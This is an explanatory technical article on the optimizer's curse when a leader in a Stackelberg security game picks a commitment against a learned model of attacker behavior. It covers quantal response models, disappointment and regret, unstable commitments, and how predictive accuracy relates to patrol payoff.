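# The optimizer's curse in commitments chosen against learned models of behavior

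## Committing first against a predicted response

A Stackelberg game models two parties who act in turn. The leader commits to a strategy first, and the follower sees that commitment before choosing a response. Economists devised the model for competing firms, one of which fixes its output before the other. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists later uses in pricing, contracts, road tolls, airport security and protecting wildlife from poachers.

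To choose well, the leader has to know how the follower would respond to each possible commitment. Usually the leader does not know this, and so trains a model on the follower's past behavior and picks the commitment that scores best under the model. The leader tends to get less from that commitment than the model predicted, an effect known as the optimizer's curse, and may also have passed over a better one.

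### Why moving first can help

In a security game, the leader is a defender with fewer guards than places to guard, and the follower is an attacker who chooses one target. The defender commits to a coverage probability for each target, which is the chance that a guard is there at any given time. The attacker has watched the patrols long enough to learn these probabilities but cannot know where the guards will be today. If a lone guard always stands at the north gate, an attacker who has watched will use the south gate. Tossing a coin each morning to choose the gate would let the guard stop half of the attempts at either one.

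*Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, gives an example with four targets and two guards. The first three columns below and the best coverage come from the survey, and the last column follows from them.

| Target | Defender's payoff if attacked (covered / uncovered) | Attacker's payoff (covered / uncovered) | Best coverage | Defender's expected payoff if attacked |
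|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 / −1 | −1 / 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 | −1 / −2 | −4 / 2 | 0.33 | −1.67 |
| 3 | 0 / −3 | −4 / 4 | 0.50 | −1.50 |
| 4 | −2 / −10 | −5 / 10 | 0.67 | −4.67 |

At this coverage, the attacker expects zero from every target. For target 4, for example, a two-thirds chance of losing 5 cancels a one-third chance of gaining 10. The attacker is indifferent, but the defender much prefers an attack on target 1. Slightly reducing coverage of target 1 makes it the attacker's strict favorite and keeps the defender's expected payoff very close to −0.50.

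That only works if the defender cannot go back on the commitment. A defender free to react would expect the attack on target 1 and move a guard there, and the attacker would foresee this and go elsewhere. If both sides choose at the same time, the Nash equilibrium (where neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone) has the same coverage as the table, but the attacker spreads attacks over all four targets and the defender expects about −1.32. Commitment gains the defender about 0.8 of a point here, although the patrol schedule hardly changes.

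Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, proved that this overlap is common. The defender's best commitment is also a Nash strategy whenever a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any subset of them. In other games, the best commitment can differ from a Nash strategy. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, uses a game with two actions for each side in which the leader gets 1 when both move at once, 2 by committing to a fixed action, and up to 2.5 by committing to a random mixture.

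*Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) shows that, in theory, the leader's equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as those from simultaneous play, because the leader could always commit to the strategy it would have played anyway. The guarantee assumes that the follower sees the commitment and believes it. Few defenders sign anything binding, so the usual justification for this assumption, set out in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016), is reputation. A defender who randomizes patrols in the same way for months becomes known for it, provided the attacker watches for a while before acting.

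### The leader's problem

Write x for the commitment and q for the response function, the true mapping from each commitment to the follower's behavior. In a security game x lists the coverage of every target and q(x) lists the probability of an attack on each one. If U is the leader's expected payoff, the leader's problem is:

choose x to maximize U(x, q(x))

The commitment affects the outcome both directly and through the poachers' response. More coverage at the waterhole protects the waterhole, but it also sends some poachers to the ridge. A park service that treated last year's attacks as fixed and moved its rangers to meet them would be solving a different, easier problem.

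In the four-target example, the leader could work out q because the attacker's payoffs were in the table and the attacker made no mistakes, but neither condition usually holds. Personnat, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* that a leader may know the general form of the followers' payoffs and still not know what mix of followers it faces. People also don't always make the choice that is best for them. According to Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, a defender who assumes perfect rationality is vulnerable to attackers who decide in some other way, and also misses the chance to exploit their known weaknesses.

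Early security applications relied on experts to judge what attackers wanted. Where attacks are frequent, records of them can partly replace that judgment. For example, rangers who find poachers' snares learn where poachers went under a known level of patrolling. The estimate of q fitted to such records is the behavior model, written q̂ ("q-hat"). Fitting it requires assuming a form for q, and three forms are standard.

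**Exact best response.** The attacker chooses the target with the highest expected payoff, so qᵢ(x) is 1 for that target and 0 for the rest. Only the attacker's payoffs need to be estimated. By convention, the attacker breaks ties in the leader's favor, because the leader could have induced the same choice by changing the coverage slightly. This makes the model sensitive to small changes in behavior. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) proves that, for almost all payoffs, a best commitment that involves randomizing is unstable under small deviations in how the follower responds.

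**Quantal response (QR).** The attacker chooses better targets more often, but not always:

qᵢ(x) = exp(λ Aᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(λ Aⱼ(x))

Here Aᵢ(x) is the attacker's expected payoff from target i, and λ sets how closely the attacker follows those payoffs. At λ = 0 the attacker chooses uniformly at random, and as λ grows the choice approaches the exact best response. McKelvey and Palfrey introduced the model in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (1995) and fitted it to laboratory data. Yang and colleagues applied it to a web game modeled on the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport, in which players pick one of eight gates knowing that three have guards. One gate had coverage of 0.59, a reward of 8 and a penalty of 3, so it was worth about 1.5 points on average. With λ at 0.76, a value fitted to play in this game, a player is about twice as likely to choose a gate as one worth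 a point less.

**Subjective utility quantal response (SUQR).** Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the random choice but dropped the idea that people compute expected payoffs. Their attacker scores each target by a weighted sum of its features. In the form most common in later work:

qᵢ(x) is proportional to exp(w xᵢ + vᵢ), with w negative

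The weight w sets how strongly coverage deters the attacker, and the target value vᵢ sets how attractive target i is apart from its coverage. In the original version, vᵢ combined the attacker's reward and penalty. For a park, it can be a function of animal numbers, distance from the boundary and similar features, so the model can make predictions for places rangers have not patrolled.

Nguyen and colleagues estimated weights of −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty from 33 people playing ten games. On those figures, ten percentage points of extra coverage cut the odds of an attack on a gate, relative to any other gate, by more than 60%, and it would take about 2.7 extra points of reward to offset that. The researchers then compared predicted and observed choices in 100 other sets of payoffs. SUQR's predictions passed a standard statistical test of fit in 51% of them, compared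 with 8% for QR.

### Fitting a model, then optimizing against it

The usual procedure has two stages, and is called two-stage learning. The data are pairs: a coverage that the defender used, and the target that the attacker then chose. Sinha, Kar and Tambe (2015), in *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, treat the response function itself as the thing to learn from such pairs, and fit it by maximum likelihood, which means picking the parameters under which the recorded attacks were most probable. Perrault, Wilder and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, write the quantity to minimize for each past game as a cross-entropy:

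−Σᵢ q̃ᵢ log q̂ᵢ

where q̃ᵢ is the share of observed attacks that fell on target i. The leader's payoff U appears nowhere in this formula. A prediction error at a worthless target counts in the same way as an error at a precious one. (Decision-focused learning, the main alternative, trains the model on the payoff of the commitments it leads to.)

In the second stage, the leader replaces q with q̂ and chooses x to maximize U(x, q̂(x)). This is awkward to compute with QR or SUQR because the payoff can have several peaks, so Yang and colleagues used a local search restarted from random points. The leader then deploys the best commitment it finds, x̂, against the real follower.

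Versions of this procedure differ in how much of the follower's behavior they learn from data. The program that has placed checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport since 2007 assumes a perfectly rational attacker, while the US Coast Guard's patrol planner, in use at Boston since April 2011, uses a quantal response model, according to An and Tambe's *Game Theory for Security*. Anti-poaching systems fit their models to ranger records. For AI agents, *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) treats the probability of auditing each report as the commitment. *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (2026) optimizes the leader's policy against a simulator or a calibrated stand-in, because the real response of language-model agents is unknown, noisy and expensive to measure.

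### Promised value, realized value, disappointment and regret

Once the leader has chosen x̂, four quantities describe how the choice turned out.

- The promised value is U(x̂, q̂(x̂)), the leader's payoff as computed with the behavior model.
- The realized value is U(x̂, q(x̂)), the leader's expected payoff from the same commitment against the true follower.
- Disappointment is the promised value minus the realized value.
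- Regret is the highest realized value that any commitment could have achieved, minus the realized value of x̂.

The realized value in the second definition is an expected value, so a bad month of poaching under a good patrol plan is bad luck and does not by itself change it.

Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, make almost the same distinction between "booked" and "realized" value. They proved that if the real attacker is even slightly random, a defender who assumes the attacker will break ties in the defender's favor overstates the value of its commitment. The overstatement equals the gap between the defender's payoff at the best of the tied targets and its average payoff across them. In two games about decoys on computer networks, this was about half a point in one and about seventeen points in the other.

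The four-target example shows how disappointment and regret can differ. Suppose the defender models the attacker as an exact best responder and deploys the coverage in the table, for a promised value of −0.50. If the real attacker instead picks targets at random (λ = 0), each target faces a quarter of the attacks, and the realized value is the average of the last column, −2.08. The best plan against this attacker would have kept both guards permanently at targets 3 and 4, where a guard saves the most, for a value of −1.25.

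In the reverse case, the defender believes that the attacker is random, puts its two guards at targets 3 and 4, and expects −1.25. The real attacker is an exact best responder and attacks target 2, the better of the two open targets. The defender gets −2.00, when −0.50 was possible.

| Defender's model | True attacker | Promised value | Realized value | Best achievable | Disappointment | Regret |
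|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact best responder | Random | −0.50 | −2.08 | −1.25 | 1.58 | 0.83 |
| Random | Exact best responder | −1.25 | −2.00 | −0.50 | 0.75 | 1.50 |

The first defender's result is further from the model's prediction, and the second defender has made the larger mistake. Disappointment and regret can also differ so much that one is zero while the other is large. If a model overstates the payoff of every commitment by two points, the ranking is still right, so the leader is disappointed by two points but has no regret. If a model is exactly right about the commitment it recommends but badly underestimates a better one, the leader is not disappointed and has no obvious reason to look further.

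The two also differ in how easily a leader can measure them. The leader knows the promised value before the first patrol and can get a fair estimate of the realized value from enough observed attacks under the new plan. Regret is harder to measure because it depends on what would have happened under commitments that nobody deployed.

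## How choosing the best prediction selects for error

A behavior model that is right on average can still overestimate the payoff of the commitment that the leader picks. Smith and Winkler (2006) explained why in *The Optimizer's Curse*, using decision analysis, where a consultant estimates the value of each of a client's options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. They proved that the client should expect the recommended option to be worth less than its estimate, even if none of the estimates is biased.

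### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

Suppose the client has n options. Option i has a true value v(i), which Smith and Winkler define as the value an analyst would arrive at with unlimited time, money and computing power. The consultant, with a budget of perhaps $50,000, produces an estimate V(i) that differs from v(i) by some error. The estimates are unbiased, meaning that the errors in each V(i) would average zero if the consultant repeated the analysis many times with fresh data.

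A client who chose an option before seeing any estimates would have an expected disappointment of zero. The consultant, however, recommends the option with the highest estimate, which favors both good options and options whose estimates have large positive errors.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof, in which r is the recommended option and b is the truly best option. The disappointment is V(r) − v(r), the predicted value of r minus its true value.

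1. Option b is truly best, so v(b) is at least as high as v(r). Therefore V(r) − v(r) ≥ V(r) − v(b).
2. Option r has the highest estimate, so V(r) is at least as high as V(b). Therefore V(r) − v(b) ≥ V(b) − v(b).

The disappointment is therefore at least V(b) − v(b), the error in the estimate of option b. The estimates don't affect which option is truly best, so this error averages zero, and the expected disappointment is zero or more. It is zero only if errors never raise another option's estimate above that of b.

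The same steps also limit regret. Disappointment minus regret equals V(r) − v(b), which by step 2 is zero or more on average. So if the estimates are unbiased, expected regret is at most expected disappointment. This limit is useful because a leader can measure disappointment but usually not regret. It can fail when the estimates are biased, as it did for the defender in the four-target game who wrongly believed that the attacker was random.

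A client can be disappointed even after choosing well. Andrew Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that the problem is the optimistic estimate, not the decision. Gelman's example is a decision maker who picks the better-looking of two options in each of many possible situations. Every pick can be the best available on the evidence, but the decision maker will still overestimate the value of the whole plan by averaging the winning estimates. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the contractor who wins with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the cost.

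### How large the effect is

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are all worth zero. The estimates of their value have independent, normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is above zero unless all three errors are negative, which happens one time in eight. It averages 0.85, so a client who chooses that option expects 0.85 on average but gets zero. This expected disappointment scales with the size of the errors, so it would be $8,500 if the standard deviation were $10,000.

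More options make the disappointment larger, because each one adds another chance of a large overestimate. The table shows the average of the highest estimate for different numbers of equally good options. The figures up to 10 are Smith and Winkler's, and the last comes from the same calculation.

| Number of options | Expected disappointment (in standard deviations of the error) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 |
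| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

The expected disappointment grows slowly once there are many options. Going from 10 options to 100 adds about one standard deviation of the estimation error, and even a million options would bring the total to only about 4.9 standard deviations. Considering 50 patrol plans instead of 100 therefore reduces a leader's expected disappointment only slightly. Better estimates help more, since halving the standard deviation of the errors halves the disappointment. Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which moves each estimate toward the value expected before the analysis and moves noisier estimates further.

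Equally good options are the worst case for disappointment, though regret is then zero, because any choice is as good as any other. Real differences between the options shrink the disappointment, since errors are less likely to push a worse option to the top. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values were an equal distance apart, again with errors of standard deviation 1. The figures for disappointment in the original article were wrong because of a mistake in the simulation, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after a reader noticed. These are some of the corrected results:

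| Distance between neighboring true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 98% |

The article gave 0.22 at a distance of 1.0, where the correct value is 0.54, and 0.05 at 2.0, where it is 0.21. The effect therefore shrinks much less as real differences grow than the article's first readers would have thought. The incorrect numbers still circulate, including in Ben-Haim's notes.

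Expected regret in this example, by contrast, rises and then falls as the options move further apart. It is zero when all three options are equal. At a distance of 1.0, the client picks a worse option 27% of the time and loses at least one point each time, so expected regret is at least 0.27. At a distance of 3.0, a wrong choice loses at least three points but is so rare that expected regret is below 0.1 again.

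Correlation between the errors matters too. Smith and Winkler give the case of a company comparing ways to develop an oil field, all of which depend on the same estimate of how much oil is there. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks too good, but the error does little to change which plan looks best. They illustrate this with two options of equal value, each with an estimate that is too high or too low by a fixed amount. If that amount is one point, the results are as follows:

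| Relation between the two errors | Chance that the higher estimate is too high | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 75% | 0.5 |
| Always the same | 50% | 0 |
| Always opposite | 100% | 1 |

If the errors are normal and every pair of estimates has the same correlation ρ, the expected disappointment for equally good options is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors. For example, a correlation of 0.75 halves the expected disappointment.

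### From a list of options to a set of commitments

A leader chooses among all the feasible commitments x, of which there are usually infinitely many. The proof still works because it doesn't depend on the number of options. It requires the promised value of every commitment to be unbiased. In a security game, the leader's expected payoff is an average over the targets, weighted by the probability of an attack on each. So if the predicted attack probabilities q̂(x) are right on average for every x, the promised values are too, and the expected disappointment is zero or more.

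The errors in the options' predicted values are not independent, so having infinitely many options does not imply infinite disappointment. Two patrol plans that differ by one percentage point of coverage at the ridge have nearly the same error. All the predicted values come from one behavior model with perhaps a handful of parameters, so an error in one parameter shifts many of them at once. The size of the curse depends on how many separate ways the model can be wrong and how differently each kind of error affects different plans.

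If a SUQR model's estimated coverage weight w is too negative, the model overestimates how strongly patrols deter poachers. This error doesn't affect the predicted value of a plan with the same coverage at every site, because the deterrence factor is the same everywhere and cancels out. But the predicted value of a plan that concentrates patrols on the most valuable sites does depend on w, and will usually be too high. A leader who picks the plan with the highest predicted value will therefore tend to favor concentrated patrols, and more strongly the more the model overestimates deterrence.

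Other errors shift the predictions for different plans in opposite directions. If the model overrates the waterhole's appeal to poachers and underrates the ridge's, plans that guard the ridge thinly look safer than they are, and plans that guard the waterhole thinly look more dangerous than they are. This case resembles the row for opposite errors in the table above, which had the largest disappointment. Smith and Winkler likewise expected negatively correlated errors to make the curse worse.

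The argument so far assumes that the model has the right form and that its only errors are random. A leader whose data come from a narrow range of past commitments may also face other kinds of error.

### A best commitment at the edge of a cliff

In Smith and Winkler's examples, small errors lead to small disappointments. This does not always hold when the follower is an exact best responder, because a small change in the commitment or in the follower's payoffs can switch the response completely. Even a game with one guard and two targets shows this.

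The guard is at target A with probability p and at target B with probability 1 − p. An attacker who reaches an unguarded target gets its value, 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and one who meets the guard gets nothing. The defender loses 10 if the attacker succeeds at A and 2 if the attacker succeeds at B.

The attacker expects 0.6(1 − p) from A and 0.4p from B. These are equal when p = 0.6. The defender's expected loss is therefore:

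- 10(1 − p) if p is below 0.6, because the attacker chooses A. This is always more than 4.
- 2p if p is 0.6 or higher, because the attacker chooses B. This is at least 1.2.

The best commitment is p = 0.6, with a loss of 1.2. At exactly 0.6 the attacker is indifferent between A and B and, by the usual convention, breaks the tie in the defender's favor. Guarding A more than this leaves B needlessly exposed, while guarding it less sends the attacker to A and the loss jumps to more than 4.

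Now suppose the defender has to estimate the attacker's value for A, and takes B's value to be 1 minus that estimate. If A's value is a, the attacker is indifferent at p = a, so the defender sets p equal to the estimate. Let the estimate be 0.55 or 0.65 with equal probability, so that it is unbiased.

| Estimate of A's value | Commitment p | Promised loss | Target the attacker chooses | Realized loss |
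|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 | A | 4.50 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.30 | B | 1.30 |
| Average | | 1.20 | | 2.90 |

The predicted loss averages 1.2, the true optimum, but the realized loss averages 2.9. All 1.7 points of the difference come from the low estimate. Overestimating A's value by 0.05 raises the defender's loss by only 0.1, because the guard spends slightly too much time at A. Underestimating it by the same amount raises the loss by 3.3, because the attacker goes to A after all.

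Smith and Winkler's theorem does not fully cover this case, because the estimate of A's value is unbiased but the promised values are not. At the commitment p = 0.57, the attacker would choose A, so the true loss is 4.3. The defender with the high estimate predicts this correctly, but the defender with the low estimate expects an attack on B and a loss of 1.14. The average promised loss is therefore 2.72, which is far too optimistic. At p = 0.62, the true loss is 1.24 and the average promised loss is 2.52, which is too pessimistic. An error in the attacker's values that averages to zero thus makes the average promised loss too low just below the point where the attacker actually switches from A to B, and too high just above it. A defender with a low estimate commits to a point in the range where it is too low.

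More data reduces the average loss only slightly. If the estimate were five times as accurate, at 0.59 or 0.61, the realized loss would be 4.10 or 1.22, for an average of 2.66 instead of 2.90. As the error shrinks toward zero, the average loss falls only to 2.6, halfway between the losses on the two sides of the cliff. In Smith and Winkler's examples, by contrast, the same improvement in accuracy would remove four-fifths of the disappointment.

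Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, found the same effect when the follower is the uncertain one and has to estimate the leader's commitment from a limited number of past moves. In one of their games, the leader's best commitment is to play each of two actions half the time, for a payoff of 1/2. But about half the time, the follower's estimate falls slightly on the wrong side of that even split, and the leader gets −1/2. The leader's average payoff is therefore zero, however many moves the follower observes. Muthukumar and Sahai proved that such a shortfall persists in every game where the leader has two actions, the best commitment is a random mixture, and the leader's payoff jumps at that mixture.

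Leaders who must learn a game's payoffs from noisy samples face a related limit. *Sample-Efficient Learning of Stackelberg Equilibria in General-Sum Games* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2021) identifies a gap between the true value of the best commitment and the value estimated from any finite number of samples, and proves that no algorithm can close it in general.

The size of the disappointment in this game depends a lot on how abruptly the attacker switches targets. Suppose instead that the attacker follows a quantal response model with λ = 20, and so is about seven times as likely to choose a target worth 0.1 more. Suppose the defender knows this and misestimates only A's value. The odds of an attack on A are then exp(20(a − p)), which fall steadily as p rises instead of dropping to zero at one point. The best commitment is p ≈ 0.74, with a loss of about 1.54. The defender chooses p ≈ 0.70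 if it estimates A's value at 0.55, and p ≈ 0.77 if it estimates 0.65. The predicted loss averages 1.54 and the realized loss 1.58, so the disappointment is about 0.04 instead of 1.7.

A defender who models a noisy attacker already keeps some distance from the cliff, because even a small chance of an attack on A carries a large expected loss. This protection weakens as λ grows.

### How common such cliffs are

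In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen call an optimal commitment unstable if the follower has another best response to it that gives the leader a strictly lower payoff. The gap is how much less the leader gets from the worst of these alternatives than from the expected response. In the two-target game, the attacker at p = 0.6 does equally well by attacking A, which would lower the defender's payoff from −1.2 to −4, so the gap is 2.8. The best coverage in the four-target game of the previous section is also unstable, with a gap of about 4.2 (from −0.50 to −4.67).

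Their main theorem concerns games with finitely many actions whose payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. With probability one, such a game has a single optimal commitment, and one of two things is true of it:

- it is pure, meaning that the leader always plays the same action, and it is stable; or
- it is mixed, meaning that the leader randomizes, and it is unstable.

The commitments to which a given follower action is a best response form a region with flat sides. Within that region the leader's payoff is a linear function of the commitment, so it is highest at a corner. If the best corner is not a pure commitment, it also lies in the region of another follower action, and the follower is indifferent between the two actions. With randomly drawn payoffs, the probability that the leader gets the same payoff from both actions is zero.

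A pure commitment usually avoids the problem because the follower's payoffs from two different responses to one fixed action are almost never equal. Most security games call for randomized patrols, though, so they are in the unstable group.

An unstable commitment would matter little if the gap were tiny. If the follower's payoffs are fixed and each of the leader's payoffs is drawn uniformly between −W and W, the probability that the optimal commitment is mixed and has a gap of at most g is at most a constant times g/W. So negligible gaps are rare when payoffs vary widely. This does not show that gaps are usually large, and the bound is weaker for big games because the constant depends on how many actions each side has.

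Zero-sum games, in which the follower gains exactly what the leader loses, are an exception. All of the follower's best responses then give the leader the same payoff, so every optimal commitment is stable. If the attacker in the two-target game valued A at 10 and B at 2, as the defender does, the best commitment would be p = 5/6, with an expected loss of 1.67 whichever target the attacker chose. A mistake by the follower in a zero-sum game can only help the leader. In one of Muthukumar and Sahai's zero-sum examples, the leader's expected payoff rises from 1/2 to 3/4 if the follower has seen only one of the leader's past moves.

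The theorem is about games in which every payoff is drawn separately. In a security game, the defender's payoff depends only on which target the attacker chooses and whether a guard is there, so most security games have too much structure to count as typical in the theorem's sense. The best evidence about them comes from simulations. Muthukumar and Sahai generated random games with five targets, drawing rewards between 0 and 1 and penalties between −1 and 0. When the attacker had to estimate the coverage from past patrols, the standard best commitment's average payoff was far below its ideal payoff, even with many observations. This was usually because the commitment lay on a boundary shared with other responses.

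### Moving away from the edge

In an older result, von Stengel and Zamir proved that, for almost all payoffs, the leader can get as close as it likes to the optimum without relying on the follower to break ties in its favor. This seems to make the problem harmless. In the two-target game, the defender can set p = 0.61. The attacker then strictly prefers B, and the defender's loss is 1.22 instead of 1.20.

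This shows that the optimal value is safe, but not that a leader can find a commitment that achieves it. Setting p at 0.61 works because the defender knows that the edge is at 0.60. A defender who believes that the edge is at 0.55 and adds the same margin would set p at 0.56, which is still below the true edge, and lose 4.4. With the two equally likely estimates from before, adding 0.01 to each commitment reduces the average realized loss from 2.90 to 2.86.

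The commitment also has to withstand small mistakes by the follower. At p = 0.61, the attacker expects 0.244 from B and 0.234 from A. An attacker who misjudges the difference, or does not care about it, may choose A, and the defender then loses 3.9. *Pure or Unstable* likewise objects that the closer the leader stays to an unstable optimum, the less the follower has to sacrifice to do the leader serious harm.

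Errors in the leader's model and mistakes by the follower have much the same effect. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the leader is slightly wrong about the follower's payoffs, the follower's true best response will look slightly suboptimal to the leader. It makes no difference to the defender whether an attacker goes to A by mistake or because A is worth more than the defender thought. A safety margin can protect against both if it is larger than the error. In the two-target game, adding 0.06 to each estimate would keep the attacker at B in both cases, for an average loss of 1.32. Adding 0.04 would leave the low-estimate defender at p = 0.59, with a loss of 4.1. To choose between the two margins, the defender needs to know how far off its estimate of the attacker's values could be.

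## Why an accurate model can give a bad commitment

The usual test of a behavior model is how well it predicts attacks it was not fitted to. Security-game researchers used this test to choose between models, assuming that the more accurate model would produce the better patrol plan. Ford, Nguyen and colleagues (2015) checked this assumption with human players in *Beware the Soothsayer* and found that it often failed.

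### Predictive reliability

The experiment used network security games. The attacker travels through a graph from a starting point to one of three destinations, worth 3, 5 and 8 points, while the defender places a few guards on the links. If the attacker's path avoids every guard, the attacker gains the value of the destination and the defender loses the same amount. Otherwise both get zero.

The researchers generated 300 random graphs resembling road networks and kept the 15 on which different ways of planning patrols disagreed most. They recruited 551 people online and kept the data of 394, who had finished every graph and avoided paths that were certain to be guarded. Each person played all 15 graphs against one of eight defender strategies and saw no results until the end. The strategies were:

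- one maximin strategy, which makes the attacker's best option as poor as possible and needs no behavior model;
- four strategies optimized against models fitted to the attacks on the maximin strategy, namely QR, SUQR and two extensions of SUQR that add features of the path, such as its length;
- three strategies optimized against QR, SUQR and the path-length model, this time fitted to attacks on one of the previous four.

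This gave seven fitted models. For each one, the researchers measured how badly it predicted attacks on some other strategy, and how much the defender earned when people played against the model's own strategy. If accuracy is a good guide to payoff, the defender should earn more with models that have smaller errors, so error and payoff should be negatively correlated. Predictive reliability is the share of these correlations that are below −0.70.

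For comparison, Ford and colleagues also calculated it for an earlier experiment, in which people chose among 24 separate targets.

| Game | Measure of prediction error | Predictive reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 24 separate targets | Largest error | 91% |
| 24 separate targets | Average error | 85% |
| Network games | Largest error on any path | 23% |
| Network games | Largest error on popular paths | 24% |
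| Network games | Average error on popular paths | 22% |

A popular path is one that drew at least 10% of the attacks.

The contrast is real but smaller than it looks. The earlier experiment compared only two models, QR and SUQR, and a correlation computed from two points is always −1 or +1. The 91% therefore means that the more accurate model led to the higher payoff in 30 of 33 comparisons, whereas guessing would be right about half the time. Those 33 comparisons also reuse the payoffs from only 11 games.

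In the network games, each correlation covered three or six models, because the researchers left out any model that had been trained on the test data or had produced the strategy under test. If accuracy and payoff were unrelated and were both normally distributed, a correlation below −0.70 would occur about 25% of the time with three models and 6% of the time with six, or roughly 11% overall. The observed rate of 22–24% is about twice as high, which suggests a weak link between accuracy and payoff in these games.

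More attacks of the same kind would probably not have helped the network models, even though they had only 33 per graph to learn from and the earlier models had 330. When Ford and colleagues increased the training data step by step, most models' errors had stopped falling by 33 attacks.

### More distinct choices in the training data

Ford and colleagues propose that the kind of data mattered more than the amount. They define the exposed attack surface as the number of distinct combinations of reward and coverage available to an attacker. Two paths to the same destination with the same chance of meeting a guard count as one.

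The maximin data had an exposed attack surface of 50 across the 15 graphs. The lowest possible total was 45, because every graph had three destinations with different rewards. The other training set, from about as many people, had 86. Predictive reliability about doubled when the models learned from that set.

In the QR model, for example, if the coverage makes every path equally valuable to the attacker, the predicted attacks are spread evenly whatever the value of λ, so the attacks contain no information about λ. Maximin coverage tends to produce this situation because it evens out the attacker's options.

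The doubling is weak evidence, however, because there were only two training sets and they differed in other ways. The second had three models instead of four, so some of its correlations would have covered only two models. If Ford and colleagues applied their definition unchanged to each group, chance alone would give a reliability of about 21% for the first and 36% for the second, which could account for much of the difference.

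They also looked for features of the graphs that might explain the failures. No single feature did, but reliability tended to be poor on graphs with both few intermediate nodes and few links leaving the starting points (a correlation of 0.72). They had tried many features before finding this pattern, so it could be due to chance.

### Accuracy is an average over past commitments

The theory of Sinha and colleagues gives a better reason to care about variety. They tried to explain why accurate models had been producing poor plans, using a standard framework called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. In this framework, they treat the commitments in the data as draws from a probability distribution P and analyze how well a fitted model will predict responses to further draws from P.

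The optimizer searches all feasible commitments for the one with the highest promised value, rather than drawing one from P, so it may choose one unlike any in the data. The accuracy guarantee does not cover such a commitment. The relevant limit is the data support, meaning the range of commitments under which the leader has observed the follower.

The guarantee can be stated precisely. Let α be the amount by which the fitted model's average error exceeds that of the best model of the same form, and let β be the error of that best model. Define Δ = (α + β)^(1/3). With high probability over the training data, the predicted attack probabilities satisfy

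‖q(x) − q̂(x)‖₁ ≤ √2 Δ

for all but a fraction Δ of the commitments drawn from P. The left side adds up the errors in the attack probabilities over all targets. If α + β is 0.001, then Δ is 0.1, and the total error is at most 0.14 for at least 90% of commitments. The remaining 10% could have any error at all.

### What a guarantee about payoff requires

Sinha and colleagues need three further assumptions to get from accurate predictions to a good payoff. Here x* is the truly best commitment and x̂ is the one the leader chooses.

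1. **Smooth responses.** A small change in the commitment causes only a small change in the true and predicted responses. Moving a distance ε changes q by at most Kε and q̂ by at most 3K̂ε, where K and K̂ are constants.
2. **Data near the best commitment.** A draw from P falls within a distance ε of x* with probability greater than Δ.
3. **Data near the chosen commitment.** A draw from P falls within a distance ε of x̂ with probability greater than Δ.

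The threshold is Δ because the badly predicted commitments make up at most a fraction Δ of the draws. A neighborhood with a larger share must contain at least one commitment that the model predicts well. Under these assumptions, and with payoffs scaled to a size of at most 1:

U(x̂, q(x̂)) ≥ U(x*, q(x*)) − (K + 1)ε − 6K̂ε − 2√2 Δ

The left side is the realized value of the chosen commitment, so the three subtracted terms together limit the leader's regret. The theorem as printed has the predicted response q̂ on the left, which would make it a statement about the promised value. The proof, however, bounds the realized value, and the version above follows the proof. (One step also needs K to be at most 3K̂, which the theorem does not list.)

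The proof splits regret into two parts:

regret = (best achievable value − promised value) + (promised value − realized value)

Assumption 2 limits the first part. If the model is accurate somewhere near x*, then some commitment there has a promised value close to the best achievable value, and the promised value of x̂ must be at least as high. Assumption 3 limits the second part, the disappointment, by requiring the model to be accurate near x̂.

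A leader can check assumption 3 before deployment by comparing the recommended commitment with those in the data. Assumption 2 is harder to check because x* is unknown. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the data should cover every region of possible commitments, or at least every region that might contain the best one. Assumption 1 also fails for an exact best responder, whose behavior jumps when the coverage crosses an edge.

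The bound is too loose to certify a real patrol plan. α + β would have to be about 0.00004 to bring the last term alone down to 0.1. When Sinha and colleagues fitted SUQR to a year of poaching records from a park in Uganda, the error reached 1.8 in the worst test split. At that level Δ is greater than 1, and no data set could satisfy assumptions 2 and 3. The theorem is more useful for showing which data a leader needs.

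### A perfect fit at a single commitment

Sinha and colleagues consider an extreme case in which every recorded attack took place under one poor commitment, x₀. With enough attacks, a model can predict the response to x₀ almost perfectly, and its accuracy guarantee will be excellent because P contains only x₀. If responses are smooth and the best commitment is much better than x₀, the best commitment must be far from x₀. Assumption 2 then fails, and the model may be badly wrong about all the commitments worth choosing.

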